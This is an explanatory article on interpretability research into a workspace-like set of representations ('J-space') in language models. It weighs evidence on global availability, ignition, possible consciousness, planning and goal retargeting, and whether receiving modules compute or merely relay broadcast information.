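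The model could also represent two concepts at the same token while copying out an unrelated sentence. But it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic when it also had to represent another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate. People in dual-task experiments usually respond later, whereas a language model puts every token through the same number of layers, so a conflict between tasks has to appear as weaker representations or more mistakes.

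### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic also invited Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Privileged set. Some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
- Privileged stream. These representations form a unified stream. For example, what is already in the stream affects what can enter, and the contents influence the rest of the model through shared mechanisms.
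- Workspace. The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but such a set need not be unified. They imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence between the two groups. This model would have nothing that corresponds to the single reasoner, yet the lens would find both groups, since both make the model more likely to say certain words. A method that looks for directions with large effects on the output should also find directions with large effects inside the model, even if those directions work in different ways.

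The limited capacity of J-space is some evidence for a stream. However, the lens can only find concepts with single-token names. It may miss "sheepdog", for instance, so the real capacity could be larger. The chains of reasoning show that one content affects the next, but not that everything present at a given moment helps determine what enters next.

Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence of a shared mechanism. Attention heads carry information from one token to later ones, and some relay J-space contents especially well. The researchers planted a concept while the model was reading, then asked whether it detected an implanted thought. The model reported the concept in 54 per cent of trials. When they disabled the top 1 per cent of these attention heads, the figure fell to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues reply that the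 heads were selected by average scores, so each might carry only a fragment of J-space or copy it imperfectly. They also point out that nobody has yet explained how a content enters J-space.

Arithmetic and a second concept interfered with each other even though their contents are quite different, which counts against the proposed separate groups. But overlapping representations can also cause interference, as Musslick and Cohen propose for people, and then no single medium would be needed to explain it.

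Even a unified stream would give the model access unity only if the model could use the contents in combination. A reading of J-space that includes "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether or how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that J-space has more structure than a list of words. Correct answers to two-step questions show that the model can combine some contents, but not that it can combine any two that are present together.

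The third claim has the least support. The researchers did not look for specialised modules that work independently, and a language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits. Butlin and colleagues do not object to the name "global workspace", but they think readers should not take it to mean that the researchers found everything the theory describes.

Specialised parts are easier to identify in models that also process images, because these have a separate vision component. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to several such models. They could read an object's identity and colour from parts of an image, and the question asked affected which of these became accessible in the language component. Swapping the concepts could redirect answers that needed several steps of reasoning. In a model they trained themselves, concepts became readable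 early in training, but the question did not reliably affect which ones were selected until later. These results connect vision with language in one system, but the lens translates everything into words, so it cannot show whether the model also shares contents that no word expresses.

### What Dehaene and Naccache make of it

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark. They conclude that the model meets their criterion for global availability and shows preliminary signs of self-monitoring. The study tests their own theory, but they also list many differences between the model and the brain.

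Dehaene and Naccache first objected that nobody had shown ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they put a blend of the inputs for two countries after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where J-space becomes meaningful, the activity was close to that for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of all-or-none representation. It resembles the split in responses to a faint vowel, although the model's activity settles on one of two interpretations, while a listener either notices the vowel or doesn't.

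Unlike the neuronal workspace, J-space uses the same units as automatic processing. It also has no loops to sustain a content, because a language model passes information through its layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a series of layers could partly substitute for a loop, and that the model forms a larger loop when it takes the tokens it has written as input.

A model can also look back at any earlier token, so its memory of a text is very different from a person's. In humans, linking two events across a gap of a second or two seems to require conscious access. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, Anthropic tested the model on sequences in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, removing J-space impaired the model's predictions when other words came between these two words, but not when they were adjacent. So J-space may help the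 model connect contents over time, even though it can still look back at the earlier word.

Finally, the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a sense of a continuing self. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Before this training, the model already relied on J-space, but the contents did not consistently reflect anyone's point of view. Afterwards, J-space contained the assistant's likely reactions even while the model was reading the user's message. A small, widely shared medium can therefore exist without any representation of a single reasoner that owns its contents. This fits Baars's view that lasting contexts supply the observing self.

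The model's descriptions of its own experience are a poor guide to whether it has anything like felt unity. Removing part of J-space made these descriptions flat and mechanical, but it did the same to the model's descriptions of other people's experiences. The change may therefore show only that J-space helps the model write about experience. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences, and say it is unclear whether the subject of any experience would be a single pass through the layers or something that lasts over many tokens.

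### Changing a fact and changing a goal

Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes an intermediate fact, but the goal is still to give a number of legs. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" likewise changes what the model represents about the passage, while the question stays the same. These results show that the model can use a new value in an existing procedure, as a calculator can. They don't show retargetable search, which requires a replaceable goal.

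When given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model had "fight" in J-space before it began the second line, which it completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme served as a target, and the model chose words that led to it.

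This is planning, but it may not be search. The model could have learned that "morning" often comes before "light", in which case it would need only that association and would not have to compare alternatives. The evidence for search would be stronger if a new rhyme forced the model to rebuild most of the line, or if the model started on one route and switched to another when the first did not fit. Nanda failed to reproduce the poetry result on Qwen, and his attempt with arithmetic also failed. He says the cause could be a mistake in his experiment or a weaker model.

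In another test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended with A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice. When the outcome was happy, words such as "repeat" appeared in J-space and the model chose A. When it was sad, words such as "switch" appeared and it chose B. Swapping these words reversed both choices. The swap left the goal of getting good outcomes unchanged and replaced a strategy the model had already selected. The test therefore shows that the result of an evaluation passes through J-space, but not that the evaluation happens there.

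A third test actually changed the model's goal, through its instructions. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either the country implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of J-space hardly affected its ability to name France when that was the task, but made it wrongly name France about five times as often when asked for a different country. The model needs the concept there to hold back an obvious answer, which is a form of control. However, the researchers did not swap the goal inside the model, and avoiding one answer is much simpler than finding a plan.

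Opus 4.5 showed the clearest sequence of steps when it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The results 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of J-space in that order as the computation moved through the layers. The model chained these steps without writing any of them down, but the expression specified each step, so the model did not have to search for them.

The puzzle with the numbers 3, 4 and 2 would be a better test. Researchers could keep the numbers the same and change the target from 10 to 14 in J-space. If the model then added 2 to 12 instead of subtracting it, they would have changed its goal. They would also need to find results that the model computed and discarded, such as 8, which cannot be used to reach 10. The model can make only a limited number of successive attempts in a single pass through its layers, so a longer search would probably have to continue in the text it writes, which could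 serve as a record of its earlier attempts.

### Whether the receiver does any work

Even when a system needs a broadcast to produce an answer, the process that receives it may only pass on a result from elsewhere. Blocking the broadcast cannot reveal this, because the system fails whether the process works out the result itself or only passes it on. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a test that can distinguish the two cases.

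The researchers use a small network in which one module stores who is holding each object and another stores where each person is. In the first story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ask where the football is in the first story, but replace the first module's message with the one it sent in the second story. If the second module ignores the message, it answers "room". If the message contains the answer and the second module passes it on, it answers "kitchen". If the message says that Bill has the football and the second module looks up Bill in its own memory of the first story, it answers "hospital".

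In He and Wu's main models, where modules were connected only through a workspace, 97 per cent of answers were of the "hospital" kind, compared with 0.4 per cent without the replacement. But this depended on training. Of two models with the same design but different training data, one learned to combine the message with its own memory, and the other learned to relay a finished answer. In another design, a single module could read all the facts, and the model barely used the broadcast. When the broadcast was cut off, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct.

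He and Wu have not applied the test to J-space, though they name it as the natural next target. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence against simple relaying, because the same swap of "France" for "China" produced the right capital, language and continent, which no single finished answer could do. Ordinary facts are poorly suited to the full test because they stay the same in every story. Beijing is always the capital of China, so relaying that answer and looking it up give the same result. A passage with invented facts that change from story to story would distinguish the two.

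A model could pass the test without searching among plans. In the models that combined information, the message worked by changing which record the receiver looked up. When He and Wu restored the original lookup but left the new message in place, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The broadcast served as a coordinator by controlling what one specialist retrieved, and none of the modules had to compare plans.
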